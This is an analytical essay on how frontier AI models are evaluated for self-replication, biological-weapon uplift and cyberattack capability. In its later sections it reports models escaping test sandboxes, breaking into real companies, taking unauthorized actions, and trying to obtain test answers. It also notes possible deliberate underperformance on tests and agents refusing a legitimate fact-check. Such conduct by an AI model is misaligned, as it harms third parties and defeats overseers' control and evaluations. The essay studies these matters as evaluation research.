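Air and colleagues describe two threat models. In one, a criminal or a hostile government releases a self-replicating model on purpose. The attacker can download an open-weight model, so the model doesn't need to be able to steal weights from a developer. If the model spreads to other people's computers, it also doesn't need to pass identity checks or pay for a cloud account. A model could therefore fail all the RepliBench tasks that test these abilities and still be dangerous. The Fudan result is not much use for judging this threat, because an attacker who already has the files and a suitable machine can start another copy by hand. The hard part is getting into other people's machines, which only Palisade's test included.

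In the other threat model, an AI agent replicates on its own initiative. If it runs on a closed model, it has to get the weights out of the developer's systems, find computing power, and keep running after people start looking for it. RepliBench has tasks for each of these. The Fudan researchers supplied the weights and the computer. In the 2025 trials they set a time limit, to represent the time before a supervisor notices, but nobody searched for the copy afterwards.

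A threat model thus supplies the conditions that the phrase "can replicate itself" leaves out. Once evaluators fix these conditions, whether a model would succeed under them is a question of fact, and a test can give the wrong answer.

How evaluators should count refusals also depends on the threat model. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of Palisade's 124 requests, and the 19 percent success rate excludes those refusals. If they count as failures, the rate is 7 percent. A criminal can reword the request or train the refusals away, so 19 percent is the better guide to what a criminal could achieve. When an agent acts on its own initiative, no one is there to do this, and the evaluator needs to know how often the agent would try to replicate. AISI had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously.

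Air and colleagues say that most of the failures after the second agent started were caused by slow file transfers and the model running out of room for text, "rather than capability limits". This is fair if an attacker could easily fix such problems. Otherwise, the problems limit what the model can do in that situation as much as a lack of skill would.

Threat models can also be wrong. In May 2026, Air and colleagues thought the main obstacle outside the laboratory was finding vulnerable servers with powerful processors. Five months later, Zhou and Freeman were testing television boxes, and a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. According to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic expects such systems to spread slowly. Even so, an evaluator who had treated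 the shortage of suitable servers as a permanent barrier would have had to start again.

Even the meaning of "self" depends on the threat. The forum post *Personality self-replicators* points out that some AI agents are defined by small text files of about 50 kilobytes. Such an agent could copy those files to another computer and keep using the same company's model over the internet. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much. By the Fudan definition, the small agent has not replicated, because its copy depends on a server it did not copy. That is the right verdict for someone who wants to know whether the model's developer could still switch the agent off, but someone trying to stop an agent that runs scams would count every copy as a replication.

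### The case for a simple test

A defender of the Fudan study can reply that an easy test is useful as an early warning. A system that cannot copy itself when it has the files, the computer and the login details is unlikely to manage with less, so an easy test should give a warning before a realistic one does. It is also cheap enough to repeat on dozens of models. Pan and colleagues called their findings "a timely alert", and 17 months later Palisade showed that newer Qwen models could break into a machine and then copy themselves to it. Casanova-Mazet, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said of Palisade's results that "what is genuinely new is the trajectory". AISI similarly defends RepliBench as a source of useful information about models that could not yet replicate in practice.

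This is a good reason to run simple tests, but it does not support the announcement that models had crossed a red line. The 2024 paper left the harder problem of acquiring resources to later work. The tests may also be less informative as a warning than they seem. In the 2025 follow-up, success at replication had a correlation of 0.694 with scores on LiveBench, a test of general ability. Squaring this gives 0.48, so the two measures share about half of their variation, and evaluators could have gotten much of the warning from an ordinary benchmark.

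Failing a simple test can also be reassuring, but only if the testers tried hard enough to make the model succeed. If Pan and colleagues were right about OpenAI's and Google's scaffolding, the companies were reassured too early.

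## Biological weapons: from knowledge tests to laboratory trials

Self-replication happens on computers, so testers can build a test quite close to the event they fear. They can't do this with biological weapons, because making one takes materials, equipment and weeks of handling living things, and no responsible evaluator would let volunteers attempt the dangerous steps. Most biology tests therefore measure something much further from the harm, such as how well a model answers a virologist's questions. Anyone who relies on the scores has to infer how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

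*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's dangerous capability as its ability to advance an adversary along a "misuse path", the sequence of steps from using the model to causing harm. How far a model advances someone depends on who they are. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a state laboratory already has the staff, money and equipment that a novice lacks, so the same model creates different risks depending on which of them uses it.

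In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Stephen Turner, a data scientist who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, reviews research on what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. To cause an outbreak, an attacker who knows some virology would also have to troubleshoot, do practical laboratory work and arrange everything needed outside the laboratory, and a novice would have to be able to use advice. Using a result about one of these requirements to draw a conclusion about the next takes an assumption, and researchers have checked some of these assumptions much better than others.

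### Questions about virology

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which appeared in April 2025, consists of difficult questions about laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which includes another model's results on the test, describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of them with images. It says VCT measures "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

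When the test came out, virologists with internet access averaged about 22 percent on questions chosen to suit their specialities. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8 percent. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored about 61 percent, according to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tests new models before release.

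The experts scored low partly because of the format. Each question lists several statements, and a person gets credit only for picking all the true ones and no others. If an expert has a 74 percent chance of judging each of five statements correctly, independently of the others, her chance of getting the whole question right is 0.74⁵, or about 22 percent. To reach 61 percent, she would need to judge about 91 percent of the statements correctly. So although GPT-6.2 Astra's score is nearly three times the experts' score, the model doesn't necessarily know three times as much virology.

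A score measures knowledge only if the model chose the right statements because it knew the virology, not because of clues in the wording. Some evidence supports this assumption. SecureBio also used an updated version of the test that is harder to solve by shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra again scored about 61 percent. If the two versions are otherwise equally difficult, shortcuts probably contribute little to the score.

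Troubleshooting questions are closer to laboratory work than factual questions are, since an attacker's experiments would also go wrong. But a good score suggests that a model could help a novice fix a failed experiment only if the novice would describe the problem roughly as the question does. The virologist who wrote the question knew which details mattered, while a novice may not notice them or know what to call them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) make this objection to VCT and similar benchmarks, whose questions use experts' terms although people often read the scores as predictions of how useful a model would be to novices.

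In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, OpenAI raises a related problem with images. Existing benchmarks use charts and images that scientists selected for their papers, whereas everyday results are often ambiguous. OpenAI's benchmark, BioBasicsBench, has 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data.

### Written protocols and simulated laboratories

Other tests cover longer pieces of work. In a study that CSIS cites, non-experts tried to write a protocol, or set of laboratory instructions, for a virology procedure. Those who used a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 34 percent of the group with the model would have. This large improvement in writing protocols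 implies a similar improvement in laboratory work only if people with a feasible protocol can usually carry it out.

Evaluators can also simulate the laboratory. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of one such test by Sequitur Research. (A system card is the safety document a developer publishes with a model.) GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation and plan how to check the results. It operated the instruments, handled samples and recovered from mistakes without further guidance. The task would take several weeks in a real laboratory.

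This test assumes that simulated samples and instruments fail in the same ways as real ones. It also assumes an advanced, well-resourced facility, so a good score would be most relevant to an attacker with a highly automated laboratory, where manual skill matters less. OpenAI says that it does not yet have even a rough threshold for the level of uplift that would be concerning, so nobody had decided what should follow from GPT-6.2 Astra's score.

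### The trial with novices

A direct test of whether models help beginners with laboratory work requires putting beginners in a laboratory, which Hong and colleagues did over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. They gave everyone four hours of training in using AI models, then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without classifiers, the automatic filters that normally block dangerous requests.

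The participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together these stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and the list of available materials included some irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the models, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

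The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five people with the internet alone (6.6 percent). At growing cells, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 6 percent of the time. People with models also finished growing cells about six days earlier on average.

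Evaluators can express uplift in several ways. For growing cells, the models raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points, which is equivalent to multiplying that rate by 1.25 or the odds of success by about 1.8. Only the odds figure is comparable with the 4.7 from the protocol study. The meaning of "uplift" also varies. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), some organizations use the word for any improvement in human performance, others use it only for help with causing harm, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model to the next.

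The trial was too small to settle its main question because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to complete the central tasks. At the low success rates observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters to models multiplying them by 2.6.

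Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that models make people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also tracked 22 smaller steps within four of the tasks. For 21 of them, a larger share of people with models than without completed the step. These results suggest a modest benefit, though the researchers chose the pooled analysis only after seeing how few people finished.

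After the trial, but before learning who had been in which group, the researchers lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, to allow for limits on the materials they had supplied. This was fair to both groups, but a strict operationalist would have to say that they had changed what it means to produce a virus.

### Why high scores and small uplift can both be correct

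VCT measures how well a model answers questions, and the trial measured uplift. Suppose a task requires both the right instructions and practical skill, and 10 percent of beginners have enough skill. If a model raises the share of beginners who get the right instructions from 60 to 90 percent, and getting them doesn't depend on skill, the success rate rises from 6 to 9 percent. With 76 people in each group, that would be about five successes against seven, a gap too small to distinguish from chance even if the model's advice was excellent.

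The trial's records partly support this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if beginners need to watch someone do the work. But on the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, so people with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner but didn't get them right more often.

Some participants may also not have gotten all the help the models could give. Forty percent of those with models never uploaded an image, although more than half of the VCT questions in the Beam report's version include one. But using the models more did not predict more success at growing cells, so encouraging people to use them more might not have helped. It is impossible to tell from the trial how much each of these factors contributed.

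More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult for novices because people usually learn sterile technique and how to recognize healthy cells from a mentor. A developer that had picked this skill as the bottleneck and tested whether models could teach it would have been guarding against help that many novices didn't need.

The trial used older models, which limits what it can show about current ones. It began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. Since then, the best VCT scores have risen from around 44 to 61 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that laboratory tests of proteins designed by the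 company's newer models found evidence of binding to five targets. Newer models probably suggest the wrong DNA sequence less often, but beginners' manual skills are much the same as they were in 2025.

Current models may therefore give novices more help than the trial measured, but the trial provides no way to calculate how much more. Wedgwood used two firings to draw the line that converted his clay scale to Fahrenheit, whereas a single trial gives only one very uncertain point on a graph of uplift against test scores.

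### The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI has two biological thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of tests for High and Critical, and a third for information only. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model released a few weeks earlier, range from questions about knowledge and protocols to virology troubleshooting and predictions of what proteins do.

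OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, meet the High threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that they scored slightly lower than the previous models on the High tests and slightly higher on the Critical tests. Mowshowitz doubts that the models have reached Critical but is not confident, partly because a model may recognize a test and deliberately do badly.

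Several of the newer tests are meant as proxies for abilities that are hard to test directly. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about each experiment and estimates how likely the result is to support a given hypothesis. OpenAI uses the test to explore whether a model could help researchers decide which ideas to test, though 21 results are too few for a precise answer.

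In EUREKA-Bench, a model must invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as predicting how stable a protein will be. OpenAI is concerned that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that nobody has anticipated. It calls a method's accuracy and novelty together "a useful proxy for this capability". The premise is that a model that finds original solutions to these problems would also devise original threats.

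OpenAI tested this more directly by inviting two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. In the passage Turner quotes, they concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. If a model did very well on EUREKA-Bench but failed an exercise like this, that would be good reason to doubt the proxy. But the experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, so their verdict is weak evidence about what a specialist could get from the model with more effort.

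SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. SecureBio is fairly explicit about what its tests are meant to measure. Its knowledge benchmarks measure whether a model can correctly answer difficult questions from biological research. Other tests measure whether a model working as an agent can design and carry out multi-step tasks. In one of these, the model had to reproduce published AI tools for biology, and its versions sometimes outperformed the originals. SecureBio also measured how often the model refused hazardous and harmless requests, and its virologists questioned the model themselves.

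SecureBio found no "distinct step change" in biological capabilities. The model scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on VCT and slightly higher on a test about human pathogens, but lower on tests of molecular biology and highly specialized knowledge.

These scores leave out questions that the model refused to answer, so SecureBio says they measure how well the model does when it answers, not how much help the public can get from it. SecureBio's most important finding came from a test of whether a model will help someone get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's separate biological classifiers switched off, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 percent of these requests, whereas earlier models had refused them all. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every one. The versions with full safeguards blocked every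 request throughout.

Refusals can also stop legitimate work. When Turner asked a group of AI agents to check the facts in his review, nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject, so he checked the review himself. The models may well have known enough to check the facts.

### Joining the links

Suppose that researchers had good evidence for each step from a test score to real harm. Someone might think that they could simply put the steps together. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that this doesn't follow. If C₁ and C₂ are two inferences, and Warr means that the evidence for an inference is good enough for its intended use, then

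Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁),

where C₂ ∘ C₁ means making the first inference and then the second. Good evidence for each inference separately does not guarantee good evidence for the two combined.

One reason is that the conclusion of the first inference may not match the premise of the second. Reynolds would have evaluators check whether the two concern the same object, population, conditions, outcome and period. The biology studies differ in nearly all of these.

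| | Who does the task | Outcome | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, as SecureBio ran it | A model, with refusals left out | Correct answers to experts' questions | GPT-6.2 Astra, late 2026 |
| The protocol study that CSIS cites | Non-experts, with or without a model | A feasible written protocol | An earlier leading model |
| The trial by Hong and colleagues | Beginners, with or without models | Completed tasks in a laboratory that the researchers supplied | Models from mid-2025 |
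| Real misuse | An attacker who has to get past safeguards | Severe harm | Whatever the attacker can use |

Three claims each have some support: GPT-6.2 Astra knows more virology than virologists do, models help non-experts to write protocols, and beginners with protocols can do laboratory work. Together they do not establish that GPT-6.2 Astra would help a beginner to make a virus, because the non-experts in the protocol study did not use GPT-6.2 Astra, and Hong and colleagues did not give their participants protocols from that study. The word "virology" appears throughout, which makes the claims look more connected than they are.

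Reynolds describes a case from legal research in which a similar argument failed. Companies advertised their AI tools as free of hallucinations (invented answers) because the tools looked up real documents. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17 percent of queries.

Reynolds also explains why more questions of the same kind may not help. A model's VCT results fit the description "can troubleshoot virology experiments", but they fit "can answer troubleshooting questions written by virologists" equally well. Both descriptions imply the same results on every question in the test, but they could imply different results for questions from confused beginners. A few dozen questions from beginners might therefore show which description is right, while another thousand from experts would not.

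Even figures from a single trial can be hard to combine. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI models make success at a typical task about 1.42 times as likely. Cubing this figure for three tasks gives 2.9, but their estimate for completing all three central tasks, from the same statistical model, is only 1.32. The 1.42 is a prediction for a new person attempting a new task, and people who can finish all three tasks may be those who needed the least help.

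The last step, from the trial to real misuse, has the least evidence behind it. It assumes that attackers resemble the participants and face similar obstacles. Attackers would have some advantages, since they could study at home, ask other people for help and take longer than eight weeks. But other differences would make their job much harder. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, and no participant had to combine the steps into one continuous project. An attacker would also need a dangerous organism, a way to use it, and a way around safeguards and the police. Some of these differences would change how much a model helps, and others would make success unlikely with or without one.

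In his work on validity, Kane said that a chain of inferences is as strong as its weakest link. Reynolds replies that this assumes the inferences form a chain. Sometimes one study replaces another instead. The laboratory trial measured how much the mid-2025 models helped novices, so nobody needs to estimate that from VCT scores. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the only evidence is the test scores and an older trial of other models.

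### The case for acting on a proxy

Defenders of the present practice can accept all this and still object that nobody has time for anything better. The laboratory trial began in June 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. SecureBio had 18 days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. A developer that ran such a trial on each model would have to delay every release by months or release the model before it had the results.

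OpenAI faced this choice in 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that could use a computer. The company said in *chatgpt agent* that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High and added safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic took a similar precaution with one of its models that year. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

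Some simple arithmetic supports acting early. Let q be the probability that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, H the cost of the catastrophe and C the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worth having if

q × H > C.

If a catastrophe would cost 10,000 times as much as the safeguards, the safeguards are worth having even if q is only 1 in 5,000. A test result can therefore be enough to justify them if it leaves a realistic possibility that the model would seriously help novices. This is a good argument for using VCT as an early trigger, even for someone who doesn't equate a score of 61 percent with the capability to make a weapon.

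The argument is weaker as a guide to what should happen next. In April 2026 SecureBio reported that a new model had outscored all the experts on its question-based tests, but that results on agent tasks were less conclusive. Once every leading model outscores the experts, the comparison no longer helps a developer decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards than the last. OpenAI has tests for its Critical threshold, but some of its newest tests have no threshold. False alarms also cause problems, as Turner found when he tried to check his review.

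Further trials would make the proxies more useful, even if the trials always lagged behind the newest models. If researchers repeated the 2025 trial with later models, they could see whether uplift rises with VCT scores or whether beginners keep failing at the same steps as the scores rise. They would need more participants or easier tasks to get a clear answer. Counting the steps participants complete, as Hong and colleagues did, would also reveal progress that a count of finished viruses misses.

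In 2025 OpenAI treated a model as High while admitting that it lacked definitive evidence, but in November 2026 it determined that the two GPT-6.2 models meet the threshold. Models had improved a great deal in between, so the determination may well be right. However, the threshold concerns what a novice could do with a model's help, and the novices in Hong's trial did not use either GPT-6.2 model.

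## Cyberattack: test exercises compared with real systems

Hacking tests can come much closer to the real harm than biology tests can. A web browser on a tester's computer has the same flaws as a copy on anyone else's, so a model that can break into one can probably break into the other. Evaluators can also compare the tests with real events. In 2026, an AI model found a serious weakness in a proposed security standard, and models from several companies broke into real organizations' systems.

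According to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), most companies' cyber thresholds are based on one of two abilities: significantly helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or carrying out a whole attack without human help. Several companies also require that the targets be well protected. Evaluators test for these abilities mainly with puzzles, simulated networks and searches for flaws in real software.

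### Puzzles

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a tester hides secret text, called the flag, on a computer, and the model has to break in and find it. Marking is easy because the model either produces the text or doesn't.

Most of these puzzles are now too easy for the best models. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved all 35 of the puzzles Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a public set of 40, according to a summary by hugobowne. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on the institute's expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. By May, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were scoring close to 100 percent on AISI's set of narrow tasks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

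A saturated test, one on which the best models get nearly everything right, can barely distinguish between those models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks. Many of these were nearly saturated, and newer benchmarks revealed a large gap between the two models. OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag test because it was saturated.

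### Simulated networks and what they leave out

Puzzles test skills one at a time, but a real attack combines dozens of steps across many computers. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. In May AISI reported six completions in ten attempts, and three in ten on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 have since come close to completing all 32 steps of The Last Ones, so this test is nearing saturation too.

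These networks are easier to attack than many real ones, partly because nobody is defending them. In a company with a security team, someone might notice the intruder, close the stolen account and disconnect the affected machines, forcing the intruder to find another way in. Success in the simulation shows that a model can carry out a long plan, but not that it can do so against an opponent. The networks also lack the software that companies use to detect and block attacks, so a technique that works in the simulation might fail on a computer that runs such software.

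A model in the simulation also isn't penalized for setting off alarms. It can keep trying different things, and only the steps it completes count. Suppose that in a real network each of the 32 steps had a 3 percent chance of alerting someone who would then end the attack. A model that never failed a step would finish only about 38 percent of the time (0.97³²). At 10 percent per step, it would finish about 3 percent of the time.

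AISI's exercises also begin with the attacker already inside the network, but getting in can be a hard part of a real attack. The designers plant the weaknesses and arrange them in a chain, so there is always a route to the end, which a real network might not have. AISI took most of these differences into account in April, when it concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and that nobody could say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

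Tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for several developers, suggest that the missing defences matter. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model succeeded in every attempt at simulated network attacks but in only 52 percent of attempts to evade detection. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 94 and 51 percent, so evasion had barely improved. The network score alone would therefore overstate how well Astra could attack a system that people were monitoring, though these figures come from only 22 short challenges.

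Failures are also hard to interpret. Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers that come before the industrial controls, so the result was little evidence of its skill with the controls. A model that fails on one computing budget may succeed on a larger one. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that each doubling of a model's budget added roughly the same amount to its performance, with no sign of levelling off.

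### Flaws in real software

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by asking a model to attack software that people actually use. The easier version uses flaws that are already known. ExploitBench has 41 of them, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a description of each flaw and its fix, and has to develop a working attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scores 100 percent even at the lowest level of effort tested.

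OpenAI suspects that this score is too high, because Astra may have learned about the older flaws during training. On one task, Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it had been shown, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that to get in. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, but the test is supposed to measure whether a model can work out an attack from a description, which Astra didn't do on this task. ExploitGym, a similar benchmark with 869 challenges, counts a success only if the model used the intended flaw, so it would have scored this attempt as a failure. To check for memorization, OpenAI built a new set of 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

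The harder version requires the model to find unknown flaws from the start. Irregular's FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on current software and devices, with no planted weaknesses. The table gives scores from September 2026 on this and other tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks (Irregular) | 94% | 100% |
| Evasion (Irregular) | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench: long attacks in several stages (Irregular) | 27% | 59% |
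| SRE-Bench: working out how a program works without its source code, best of four tries (OpenAI) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking out of restricted environments (OpenAI) | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| FrontierCyber: attacks on real software and devices (Irregular) | 15% | 38% |

Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by expected difficulty, and its predictions were partly right. Astra did best on the easy challenges, solving 63 percent, and neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the seven "Elite" ones. But Astra solved more of the hard challenges (39 percent) than of the medium ones (30 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved about the same share of easy, medium and hard ones (14, 15 and 17 percent). This fits Voudouris and colleagues' admission that nobody yet knows which features of these tasks to measure.

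OpenAI decided that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. A model can reach this threshold by finding unknown flaws in many "hardened real-world critical systems" and turning them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser and watched without offering any ideas. Astra broke in after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that their copy, which they had assumed matched the public version, lacked some of its protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

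Irregular, however, did not see Astra successfully attack a fully hardened target. Both findings can be correct because "hardened" has no agreed meaning. The Frontier Model Forum notes that there is little consensus even on what counts as good security practice. OpenAI withheld the product names to protect users, so outsiders can't compare its targets with Irregular's.

### The flaw in HAWK

HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a browser check that it has reached a genuine website. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a competition run by the US standards agency, NIST. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that roughly halves the strength of HAWK's keys.

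Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. One Anthropic researcher worked with it, mostly advising on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant mathematics. Several copies of the model worked together. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to use it.

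For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's program needs about three hours and 42 minutes on a large server. Larger keys remain impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK to protect anything. Leiden University, one of the designers' institutions, acknowledged the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). PostQuantum.com (2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published.

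This result depends on far fewer auxiliary premises than a benchmark score does. Anyone can pick a random key, run the program and see whether it recovers the key. Memorization can't explain the result, because no one had published the attack. Nobody tested how the researcher would have done without the model, but experts had missed the flaw in two years of review, so it is hard to believe that a non-expert would have found it in a week. Like Daniell's argument about silver crucibles, this inference relies only on rough background knowledge, which is enough when the gap is so large.

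Anthropic's other result that month was harder to confirm. Mythos Preview made the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still far too slow to run, so two researchers spent nearly a month checking the reasoning. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a specialist blog, judged the two results to be very different in quality.

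In the first runs of the AES work, Mythos Preview wrote that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher and gave up. A researcher told it that models tend not to try because they think the problem is impossible, and later kept pressing it to look for new ideas. An evaluator who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failure and might have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability.

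### Tests with an open connection

On 30 July 2026, two days after the HAWK announcement, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular had built. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

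Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and used what it obtained to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no others of similar severity.

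Other developers had similar incidents. Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for letting Meta's Muse Spark model onto the internet. In September Google confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express counted three companies. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) explains that OpenAI's models found an unknown flaw in the barrier around the test and used it to reach the internet, although nobody had left a connection open.

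In the misconfigured exercises, the written description of the test was false. Bridgman demanded fully specified operations, and these were specified well enough, but nobody checked that the testers had followed the specification. On a strict reading, the runs measured hacking with internet access, which was a different concept from the intended one. They were also poor evidence about the intended concept. In at least two of the incidents, the model had trouble reaching the computer it was supposed to attack. If it had given up, a tester would have recorded a failure, even though the exercise was at fault.

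Every score from a closed exercise depends on the same premise, that the exercise was in fact closed. OpenAI's system card for Astra says that Irregular reported testing without public internet access. By September, Irregular had good reason to check this carefully, but readers of the scores still have to trust Irregular's report.

The false description also made the models' conduct harder to interpret. In July Anthropic's main explanation for the attacks was that the models treated real companies as part of the exercise because they had been told that nothing was real. It had withdrawn this explanation by September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes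 the attacks partly to recklessness and biased reasoning. A separate incident described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports this view. Mythos 5 still took unauthorized actions in a test where AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

### Which real events count

AISI's exercises started inside a network and had no defenders. In Anthropic's incidents, the models got into real systems from outside, and the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed. This is evidence that leaving out the way in and the defenders did not make AISI overstate what models can do, at least against weak targets. The models mostly used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, so the incidents are little evidence about well-defended systems. The OpenAI case suggests that leaving out defenders can matter. WUWM (2026) reports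 that the models entered Hugging Face, a company that held the answers to their test, but that the company caught them before they could get the answers.

If they had succeeded, their test score would not have measured how well they solved the exercises. But breaking through a real barrier is better evidence of hacking skill than most of the exercises. Whether the episode counts as cheating or as a demonstration of skill depends on what the evaluator wanted to know.

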